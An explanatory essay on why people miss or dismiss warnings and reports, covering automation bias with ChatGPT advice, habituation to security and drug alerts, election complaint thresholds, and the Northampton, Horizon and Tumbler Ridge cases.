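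*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Physicians given advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those given advice without errors.

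The comparison shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. A physician could have scored lower because the errors misled her, or because she did not get the help that the other group received. The trial would have needed a third group without ChatGPT to separate these effects.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, and its advice was wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice. The trial tested both cues together, so their effects can't be separated. The decision rule suggests that the traffic light helped more, because physicians can use a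 general accuracy figure to judge how often to be suspicious, but not to choose which cases to check.

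## Why repeated warnings are dismissed

When a physician closes a drug warning within a second, the software records the same click whether she considered the warning or hardly saw it. She may have judged that it was probably false, didn't apply to her patient, or wasn't worth the trouble, which is a reasoned dismissal. Or she may have hardly noticed it through repetition alone, which is habituation.

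One cause can also follow the other. Someone may read the first ten alerts, reasonably conclude that they are all false, and stop reading before a true one arrives.

### Telling the two apart

Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing about an alert and seeing whether people respond differently.

| Change | Person who judges the alert false | Person who has habituated |
|---|---|---|
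| It looks different but carries the same information | Dismisses it as before | Pays attention again |
| It is more likely to be true, but looks the same | Responds more often | Dismisses it as before |
| It stays away for a while and then returns | Dismisses it as before | Partly recovers |
| Its wording changes | Notices the change | Often misses the change |

None of these tests is perfect. People may think a new design signals a new danger, and during a break they may forget how many of the earlier alerts were false. A quick dismissal is even weaker evidence, because someone who knows an alert well can reject it quickly and for good reason.

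In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed online workers the same message many times in quick succession and then changed its content. Only 14% immediately recognised the change, according to a summary in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In a second experiment, showing the message more often cut the share who did so to about a third. Those who missed the change can't have weighed up the new message, because they hadn't taken it in, although it may have been reasonable to stop reading after so many identical ones.

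One study's result on habituation to warnings may not have replicated. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 replication that added a financial incentive and used a different statistical test from the original.

### Habituation in the brain

Most early studies inferred habituation from the fact that people ignored warnings, so using habituation to explain why they ignored them is circular. A group at Brigham Young University measured habituation more directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

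Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014), in *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply as people saw the same warnings again. It fell less steeply for repeated pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works, not a sign of laziness or carelessness. In a later study, activity dropped dramatically by the second exposure, according to the abstract quoted by security writer Bruce Schneier in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

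For that later study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) also designed a polymorphic warning, which looks different each time it appears. Both fMRI and mouse cursor movements indicated that people habituated to it less.

People need less visual effort to recognise anything familiar, so a weaker response in the brain's visual centres doesn't prove that someone will ignore a warning. They could recognise it at a glance and still obey it. The early studies also lasted a single session, so they could not show whether attention returned after a break.

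Vance and colleagues dealt with the second problem by scanning 15 people at the same time each day for five days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe each warning was. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same. Another twenty appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Each warning appeared four times a day. The researchers added new images each day to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

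The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on part of an image. The daily average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations each time a warning reappeared, a drop of about 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. Overnight they regained an average of 0.37, roughly half of the day's loss, and the rest of the loss accumulated over the week. The scans also showed some overnight recovery on the earlier days, but no significant recovery by the fifth.

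Varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. With each repetition, the number of fixations fell by about 0.31 for the fixed warnings and 0.20 for the varied ones. Attention to the varied warnings did not recover any better overnight than attention to the fixed ones.

### Three weeks of app warnings

Nobody in the scanner had to act on a warning, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on students' own phones. They built an app store and falsely told the students that it had nothing to do with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to download, try and rank three apps.

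Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this list before they started, and risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. One group saw the same warning design every time, while the other saw 16 designs over the three weeks.

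The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, of which more than a third listed a forbidden permission.

| Warning design | People | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Varied | 47 | 87% | 76% |

Refusals fell by 32 points in one group and 11 in the other, although both designs carried the same information and nothing bad happened to students in either group who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the decline could be a cry-wolf effect, in which students came to believe the warnings were empty. That could explain why refusals fell in both groups, but it doesn't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. The gap is the best evidence here that habituation changes what people do as well as where they look. The remaining 11 points could be a cry-wolf effect,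 boredom with the task or habituation that the new designs failed to prevent.

There are other reasons for caution. Changing designs may have affected students' judgement by making the warnings seem more serious. The analysis also left out 32 of the original 134 students, who took part for no more than the first week.

The students' odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day. This fits the overnight recovery in the scanner, but the evidence is borderline. The result is statistically significant only with the one-sided test the researchers used. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

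Habituation can also carry over between similar signals. Someone who swipes away dozens of ordinary notifications a day may dismiss a security warning she has never seen before, because it looks like them.

### How often people clicked through browser warnings

Browser makers can observe far more people than a laboratory can. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share statistics saw during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people bypassed to reach the page.

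| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot confirm a secure connection to the real site) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

(The Firefox figure for SSL warnings comes from a test version of the browser and about 11,000 warnings, far fewer than the others.)

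Five of the six browser warnings studied in the field stopped most of the people who saw them. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that nearly everyone ignores such warnings, but in one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings more often than malware or phishing warnings, which is consistent with both reasoned dismissal and habituation. Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always true, because Google's list of those sites contained very few mistakes. SSL warnings were commonly false, because a browser usually can't distinguish an attacker intercepting the connection from a website whose owner has let a security certificate expire. But users also saw far more SSL warnings, so they had more opportunity to become habituated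 to them.

### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

Chrome users bypassed SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, a gap of 37 percentage points. Several differences between the browsers contributed to it.

The design of the warning accounts for between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reports that when some Chrome users were shown a copy of Firefox's warning, the click-through rate fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. Firefox also had a final confirmation box, at which 15% of people turned back, and adding it might have removed another 8 points. The fall was probably due to the text, the layout or the choice of default button, since removing the picture of a policeman or restyling the page made no noticeable difference. Requiring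 a second click also had little effect, because 98% of those who clicked once clicked again.

Chrome also blocked users from opening certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, when their certificates failed, while Firefox mostly left the decision to the user. If people are especially careful on such sites, Firefox's average included careful decisions that Chrome's left out. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap between the browsers, on the extreme assumption that Chrome users would have heeded all of those warnings.

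A third difference is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits a second such site nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and bypasses one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and bypasses nine, a rate of 90%, although she has behaved the same way. The repeated warnings may also have worn down Chrome users' attention, but Chrome's rate would have been higher even if they hadn't.

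### Signs of judgement and signs of fatigue

Chrome's SSL warning stated which fault had triggered it. People clicked through 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, which showed the fault only in the final confirmation box, the type of fault made little difference to whether people went ahead. This suggests that at least some Chrome users read the warnings.

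Users were also quickest to bypass the warning for the most common fault, an unrecognised certificate issuer. About half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. The cause may equally be familiarity with the site. A site with an unrecognised issuer produces the warning on every visit, so its regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work.

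Malware warnings are a cleaner test because they looked the same whichever site they blocked. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) examined 3.9 million of them in Chrome. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones. Habituation to the warning does not explain that difference. In a separate survey of 1,397 online workers, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake.

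The reasoning that a familiar site is safe was often wrong. Attackers can break into a reputable site or the advertising network it uses, and Google then keeps the site on its list of unsafe sites until it is safe again. Someone who has visited a site fifty times without harm has good evidence about its owners, but very little about whether somebody attacked it this morning.

News reports can persuade people to heed warnings they would otherwise dismiss. In February 2013, attackers compromised an advertising network, and Chrome began to display malware warnings on popular sites, including YouTube and ABC News. Some news outlets advised people to heed the warnings. The share of warnings that people clicked through fell from 15% to 8%, then returned to 15% once the warnings had gone from those sites. The warning's design had not changed, so people were probably responding to what they had heard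 about it, although the change in the mix of blocked sites may also have contributed.

*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about warnings they had just seen. Users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, and these depended on the context. The study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, in the warnings of that time.

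### Browser warnings today

The click-through rates above are for browsers from 2013 and 2014. Google soon redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, and the click-through rate then fell from 63% to 38%. Almost all connections are now encrypted, so an unencrypted one is unusual enough for Chrome to interrupt people about it. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked permission before opening an unencrypted public site.

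Google designed Chrome's warning about insecure sites to appear rarely. Once a user allows a site, Chrome does not warn her about it again unless she stays away for at least two weeks. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In early data from the full release, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more (Help Net Security, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, 2026).

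The students in the app-store experiment saw about 24 warnings a week, so Chrome's users have far fewer chances to become habituated to this warning. These exposure figures don't show how many of the people who see the warning heed it. A click-through rate would also be hard to compare with Chrome's rate from 2013, because Chrome no longer counts a person's decision about the same site on every visit.

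### Drug alerts and repeated reminders

Clinicians override a prescribing alert when they go ahead with the prescription anyway. In a systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly and colleagues found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The studies covered different hospitals and kinds of alert, so no single figure represents them all.

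*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) compares two possible explanations for such rates, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more alerts with no new information. If they were becoming habituated, they should respond well to a new alert at first, then less and less over time.

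Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit, but the amount of work they had made no difference. About a third of reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and clinicians accepted fewer reminders when that share was higher. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as it would have if clinicians were becoming habituated to them.

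This is evidence against the simplest account, that clinicians grow numb to an alert just from seeing it often. When a reminder repeats for the same patient, the clinician may have already considered and settled the issue, and can dismiss the reminder again without further thought. But the study was observational, and patients who set off many reminders tend to have more health problems, so their clinicians may have had more urgent things to deal with.

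### Alarms in security operations centres

Analysts in security operations centres watch for attacks on their organisations' networks, and many of the alarms they receive turn out to need no action. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about how they deal with such alarms. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raised very large numbers of false alarms, which they had to check by hand.

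Many of these, however, were what the researchers call benign triggers: the tool correctly detected the activity it was built to find, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, an alarm about someone scanning the network for weaknesses is accurate even if that person is a colleague doing a planned test. To triage such an alarm, an analyst needs to know what is normal in her own organisation, and the tool often lacks that information. Dismissing the alarm can therefore be a sound decision.

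Alahmadi and colleagues also found that checking alarms is tedious and can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation. The same analyst may therefore dismiss alarms for good reasons early in a shift and out of weariness by the end. Interviews with 21 people can show that both happen, but not how often.

### What an override rate measures

Suppose two pharmacists each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are true. The first checks every alert, acts on the 20 true ones and overrides the other 980. The second overrides 98% of hers without reading them. Both have an override rate of 98%, but the second has probably missed 19 or all 20 of the true alerts. If their manager demanded an override rate of 90%, the first pharmacist could meet it only by also acting on 80 false alerts.

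Someone has to review the cases to tell justified dismissals from mistaken ones. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports such a review for outpatient prescribing. Clinicians overrode about 78% of alerts that recommended a change because of a patient's poor kidney function, and about 77% of allergy alerts. Reviewers examined samples of these overrides and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of those for kidney function.

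## What organisations do with reports and alerts

Most of the complaints an election office receives from voters will be mistaken, like most of the drug alerts a clinician receives, but the office can also compare complaints. A single complaint that a machine printed the wrong name is weak evidence of an attack, while fifty such complaints about the same contest are strong evidence.

### How many complaints an attack produces

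Bernhard and colleagues used a general model to calculate the figures of 1.25 and 20 complaints per polling place. If the official result gives the winner a margin of m, as a share of n ballots, then n × m ÷ 2 misprinted ballots must go uncorrected for the attack to succeed.

Let d be the share of voters with misprinted ballots who notice the error, report it and get a correct ballot, which makes d a reporting rate as a share of everyone exposed. To make up for the corrected ballots, the attacker has to misprint n × m ÷ [2(1 − d)] in total. A share d of these lead to complaints, so the share of all voters who complain is

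m × d ÷ [2(1 − d)]

If officials respond once complaints exceed a share a of voters, the smallest attack that changes the result will trigger a response only when

d > 2a ÷ (m + 2a)

The table applies these formulas to 100,000 voters and a margin of 0.5%, so that 250 misprinted ballots have to survive.

| Reporting rate | Ballots the attacker must misprint | Complaints | Complaints as a share of voters |
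|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 268 | 18 | 0.018% |
| 28.6% | 350 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 86% | 1,786 | 1,536 | 1.5% |

Bernhard and colleagues suggest that officials might need complaints from 1% of voters before taking a step as drastic as rerunning the election. That would require more than 80% of affected voters to report the error. Complaints from 0.1% of voters, which might be enough for an investigation, would require about 29% of affected voters to report it. In Ann Arbor, the reporting rate was 6.6% among voters who had no help. The highest rate, 86%, was in the group with a written slate and a spoken question.

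Modest improvements in voters' checking don't help much. Doubling the reporting rate from 7% to 14% only raises the number of complaints from about 19 to 41. At high rates, complaints climb steeply because each corrected ballot adds a complaint and gives the attacker a reason to misprint another.

The number of people who use the machines also matters. In Maryland, where most people mark paper ballots by hand, 1.8% of voters used ballot-marking devices. In a county of 100,000 voters that would be 1,800 people, and all 250 surviving misprints would have to be on their ballots. A reporting rate of 6.7% would again produce about 18 complaints, but that would now be 1% of the machines' users.

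In the model, the attacker picks victims at random, which is optimistic. Malicious software could instead target voters who are less likely to notice, such as those who leave contests blank or use the audio ballot.

### Complaints when nothing is wrong

The threshold officials can set depends on how many complaints they would receive without an attack. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, suggests counting spoiled ballots, which voters hand back to start over. This count has the advantage of including voters who blame themselves, such as one who tells the poll worker that she must have pressed the wrong button.

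Wallach considers an election with 200,000 ballots, of which voters spoil 1%, or 2,000, for ordinary reasons. Chance alone would rarely add more than 74 to that number, so a larger excess should get officials' attention. If an attacker had to overcome a 0.5% margin and 6.6% of affected voters reported the error, there would be about 35 extra spoiled ballots, too few to stand out. A reporting rate of about 13% would be enough to reach 74, which is much lower than the 29% and 80% above.

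This calculation assumes that officials know the normal rate of spoiled ballots. Stark and Xie (2019) argue in *They may look and look, yet not see* that they don't, because the rate varies from one election to the next and possibly with the design of the ballot. If the normal rate in Wallach's example were 1.1% instead of 1%, there would be 200 extra spoiled ballots without any attack. Wallach himself notes that nobody will know the real rate until these machines are in wide use. This is a serious problem for any threshold based only on the total number of spoiled ballots.

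Officials can learn more from the same complaints by recording what each one was about. Suppose the 2,000 ballots spoiled by voters' ordinary mistakes are split evenly among 20 contests and, within each contest, between errors that favour one side and errors that favour the other. Each of the 40 groups then has about 50 ballots. Chance would typically move a group up or down by about 7, so an attack that added 35 to one group would be obvious. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly, but officials could still compare a suspicious group with similar contests on the same ballot.

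Bernhard and colleagues recommend keeping a central record of the problems voters report during the election, including the machine, contest and candidates involved. They also recommend treating a problem as potentially serious even when the voter blames herself. Recording the contest and candidates requires the voter to reveal part of her vote, which some voters will refuse to do.

### Why officials hesitate

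A voter who complains about a printout usually can't prove her complaint, because her ballot is secret. The printout looks the same whether she touched the wrong name, the machine is faulty or compromised, or she is lying.

A low threshold for investigating complaints makes it easier to disrupt an election. With a threshold of 0.1%, a group could trigger an investigation in a county of 100,000 voters by recruiting 100 people to make false complaints. If only 1,800 people use the machines, 18 of them could reach a 1% threshold. Having few users therefore makes a fake attack easier to stage, although it also makes a real one easier to detect.

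Overreacting also causes problems. Officials who switch to hand-marked ballots in the middle of the day need enough ballots to hand out, and the votes already cast on the machines remain suspect. A forensic examination may find nothing even if there was an attack, because careful attackers can erase their traces. If officials can't tell how many votes an attacker changed, the only remedy may be another election.

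As in the chemical plant, however, officials often have a third option, which is to check the machines. They can take a suspicious machine out of service if they have another to use. Wallach suggests sending auditors to vote on the machines during the election, recording what they enter, and keeping their ballots out of the ballot box. A single altered test ballot would prove that the machine had changed a vote, which no number of complaints can do. If a machine alters 1% of ballots at random, about 300 such tests have a 95% chance of catching it.

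Stark and Xie object that an attacker could avoid these tests by altering only ballots that auditors are unlikely to imitate, such as those of very slow voters. That is a good reason not to rely on random tests alone. Auditors can also use complaints to decide which machines and contests to test first.

The next three cases show what organisations did when they received a warning. All three became public because something went badly or visibly wrong, so they do not show how often organisations handle reports well.

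### Switched votes in Northampton County

On 7 November 2023, voters in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, decided whether to keep two state Superior Court judges, Jack Panella and Victor Stabile, in office. The county's touch-screen machines print each vote on a paper card, show the card to the voter and then count it. Voters who chose "yes" for one judge and "no" for the other saw the two answers switched on the card.

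Reports of ballot errors came in from around Northampton County, Pennsylvania, on election morning, according to Votebeat's *Voting machines in Northampton County printed ballots with errors*. The county told poll workers to warn all voters about the problem before they voted. It also went to court, where a judge allowed it to keep using the machines but did not extend voting hours. WHYY's *Voting machines in one Pennsylvania county flip votes for judges* (2023) reports that the error affected every machine in use. The county executive, Lamont McClure, put the number at more than 300.

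By the standards of the complaint model, this problem was easy to detect because it affected every voter who split the two votes, on every machine, in the same way. Anyone could reproduce it in a minute by voting "yes" and "no" on a test card. If an attacker had altered one card in 200, the problem would have been harder to reproduce and detect.

Officials recognised the problem quickly but had more trouble explaining it. The county first said the machines had recorded these votes for the wrong judge both on paper and internally. McClure said staff would swap the votes back when they tabulated the results. Charles Dertinger, the county's director of administration, said only the printout was wrong and the machines had recorded the votes correctly. If he was right, swapping the votes back would have made the count wrong.

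Dertinger's explanation held up. Walker (2024), in *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county's testing processes*, explains that the machines count votes from a barcode on the card. The county and the manufacturer, Election Systems & Software, said the barcodes were correct. One of the company's employees had mislabelled the two judges in the printed text. The county's tests before the election missed the error because staff had tried only "yes" to both judges and "no" to both.

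The explanation was reassuring about the result but not about voters' ability to check their ballots, because they can read the text on the card but not the barcode, which is what the machine counts. Cards whose text and barcode disagreed came from all over Northampton County. Wallach had warned in 2019 that even one such card is evidence of a major bug or an attack, and he recommended getting rid of barcodes.

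Telling voters to expect a wrong printout was probably the best available response once officials knew the cause, since otherwise many voters would have asked for new ballots and got the same error again. But it also stopped the printout from working as a check on these two contests, because voters would have mistaken any wrong text caused by tampering for the glitch they had just heard about.

Officials needed other evidence that the machines were sound, but the county's test records were incomplete. Walker spent nearly 14 hours going through them and found more than 150 documents or sets of documents missing. None of the checklists had a machine's serial number. On one, an inspector had answered "no" to every question, which would mean the machine had failed its tests, but nobody could trace which machine it was. Walker found no sign that any machine had miscounted votes.

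The county has since given each machine its own checklist, with a section for a supervisor. The state now specifies which combinations of votes counties must test. These changes make a similar error less likely and would help officials answer future complaints.

### The Horizon helpline

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The self-employed managers of these branches, known as subpostmasters, had to balance their cash against Horizon's figures, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. They could not dispute a figure within the software and had to telephone a helpline instead.

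Many Post Office branch managers called the helpline about unexplained shortfalls. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called 91 times as his shortfalls grew to about £25,000. The Post Office sued him for the money, and he went bankrupt after losing the case. Other managers told a public inquiry that helpline staff had assured them nobody else was having such problems.

In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon's data, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, while the Post Office continued to maintain that its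 data was always accurate.

A single call about a shortfall could mean that the manager had miscounted, a member of staff had stolen the money, or the software was wrong. To tell which, someone had to compare calls from different branches and check them against Fujitsu's records of known errors. Managers could do neither. A manager who was told she was the only one with the problem lost the most useful evidence in her favour, which was that other people were reporting the same thing.

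Reporting could also make a subpostmaster's position worse. A voter who complains about a ballot gets a new one, but a subpostmaster who reported a shortfall drew attention to a debt that the Post Office expected her to pay. The Post Office answered her call and could also prosecute her. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

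The complaint model assumes that officials will act once enough people complain. But no number of reports would have led the Post Office to act as long as it blamed each shortfall on the manager who reported it.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

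In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

The reviewers had more evidence than a single alarming message. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) cites a magazine investigation that reported OpenAI banned the user for requesting advice about mass killings at a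 real shopping mall. OpenAI did not respond to CityNews' source, the Canadian Press news agency, about that investigation.

Who made the decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints by 30 people who were present at the shooting. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but the company's public relations leadership overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of public relations took part, and denied that public relations played any role. His quoted remarks do not address whether investigators recommended a referral. No court has yet settled these claims.

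### Was the threshold wrong?

A company with more than a billion users has good reasons to be careful about calling the police. Many people write violent fiction, vent anger or ask about crimes in the news. Suppose reviewers see 100,000 accounts a year that discuss violence, and ten of the account holders will go on to attack someone. If the reviewers refer eight of those ten and 2% of the others, the police will receive about 2,000 referrals, and about 1 in 250 will concern a future attacker. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would also give a low positive predictive value.

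Referrals to the police intrude on people's privacy, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users who threatened others, many people were furious, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism.

Even so, the decision rule from the chemical plant suggests a lower threshold than the one OpenAI applied, because several lives were at risk. Requiring an attack to be imminent before doing anything more than banning an account is especially hard to defend. The attack was eight months away, so a reviewer who correctly predicted it in June 2025 could still have concluded that it was not imminent. Imminence is a good reason to call the police at once without further checks, but if an attack is not imminent, there is more time to investigate.

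The police might also have been better able to interpret the warning than OpenAI, because they had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Nobody knew about both these visits and the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. Even so, a referral might not have prevented the shooting, since the police might have decided that they had no grounds to act.

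OpenAI banned the user's account but told nobody else about the problem. The ban did little to reduce the danger, because the user opened a second account and kept using it until February 2026, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found this account only after the police had named the attacker.

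### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months" before her letter of 26 February 2026. Reviewers could refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not say exactly when the change took effect.

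If the criteria changed several months before the letter, they changed before the shooting. OpenAI therefore seems to have adopted a rule that would have covered the June case, but not gone back and applied it to that case. An organisation that lowers its threshold won't know which old alerts meet the new one unless someone reviews them. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year.

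OpenAI also promised better detection of returning users, regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use, and direct contacts with the Canadian police. Two days after the shooting, the company lacked such contacts and had to ask the provincial government how to reach the police, as Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports.

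OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes an extra stage between the first review and a referral. Staff investigate the more serious cases in depth, using structured criteria and advice from mental health experts. The decision rule favours this kind of intermediate check, although OpenAI has not published how many cases reach this stage or how many it refers. Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report such cases, and the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called for a national minimum threshold for reporting so that companies could not each set their own.

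### Who can check and who bears the loss

In all three cases somebody noticed the problem and told the organisation responsible, so better detection would not have been enough. Each organisation also had an innocent or convenient explanation available: a printing glitch, a careless manager, or a user with violent fantasies. Such explanations are often right, as the one in Northampton was. The cases differed in how easily anyone could test the explanation.

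In Northampton, any voter or journalist could see the error on the card, and officials had to explain it the same day. Subpostmasters could see their shortfalls but couldn't see the software that produced them. The OpenAI reviewers had a harder problem, because no test can establish what someone intends to do in eight months' time. Counting reports would not have helped them, since there was only one user to judge. They needed more information about that user, and the police had some of it.

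The organisations also stood to lose different things by ignoring a report. Northampton's officials would have faced angry voters and a disputed election within hours. The Post Office could recover the missing money from the managers, so for years it lost little by disbelieving them. At OpenAI, a referral was certain to create work for the company and might bring criticism, while the danger of not making one fell mainly on people in Tumbler Ridge who did not know the account existed.

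## Design and training that change responses

An organisation may get no response to its alerts because the people who receive them miss or dismiss them. It can try to fix this by changing the design or number of alerts, the training people get or the rules they follow. Most such measures make people respond more often, which is useful when an alert is true but wastes effort when it is false. A higher response rate therefore does not prove that a measure works. A few measures also help people tell true alerts from false ones.

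### Warnings that interrupt

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared warnings that interrupt people in the middle of a task with one that doesn't. They told 60 people in Pittsburgh that the study was about online shopping, and had them buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a fake email threatening to cancel the order unless the shopper followed a link. The link led to an imitation of the shop's login page.

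| Warning | People who followed a link | People who then entered personal information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| Small box that did not interrupt (Internet Explorer) | 10 | 9 |
| Full-page warning (Internet Explorer) | 19 | 9 |
| Warning over a dimmed page (Firefox) | 20 | 0 |

(The paper says that 79% of people heeded the interrupting warnings. The counts above give 30 of 39, or 77%.)

The small box was no better than no warning. It took up to five seconds to appear, and if someone was already typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the login form, and two of them never saw it.

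Both of the other warnings forced people to make a choice, yet nearly half of the Internet Explorer users chose to continue. Ten of the 20 Internet Explorer users said they had seen the warning before, compared with four of the 20 Firefox users. Internet Explorer used a similar page for faulty security certificates, which are usually harmless, and several people said they always ignored it. A serious warning therefore needs to interrupt people and look different from a routine one. The comparison between browsers is imperfect because participants used the browser they already had at home, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

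Field data from Akhawe and Felt showed that interrupting people also helps outside the laboratory. In medicine, the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found support from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt. Studies of passive alerts also had positive results, but none was randomised.

People can respond correctly to a warning without understanding why. Two of the Internet Explorer users closed the warning four or five times without reading it, because they thought the website was broken. Of the people who left the fake sites, 32% believed they would lose their orders by leaving. They had recognised a dangerous page but still trusted the email that sent them there.

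Alerts that interrupt people disrupt them needlessly when false, and they work only if the system issuing them can be trusted. A compromised voting website will not warn a voter that her return code is missing, so the warning has to come from something outside the computer, such as the printed voter guide.

### Making the safe choice the easy one

A warning's layout can steer users towards one choice. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues call this "opinionated design" in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections so that the safe option was a bright blue button. To continue to the site, users had to click a plain link marked "Advanced" and then find a second link. The researchers also simplified the text, avoiding terms such as "certificate".

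A month-long experiment in 2014 tested four versions of a warning on users of Chrome's test releases to separate the effects of its text and design. Each version appeared between 4,000 and 4,700 times.

| Text | Design | Share of warnings at which users turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
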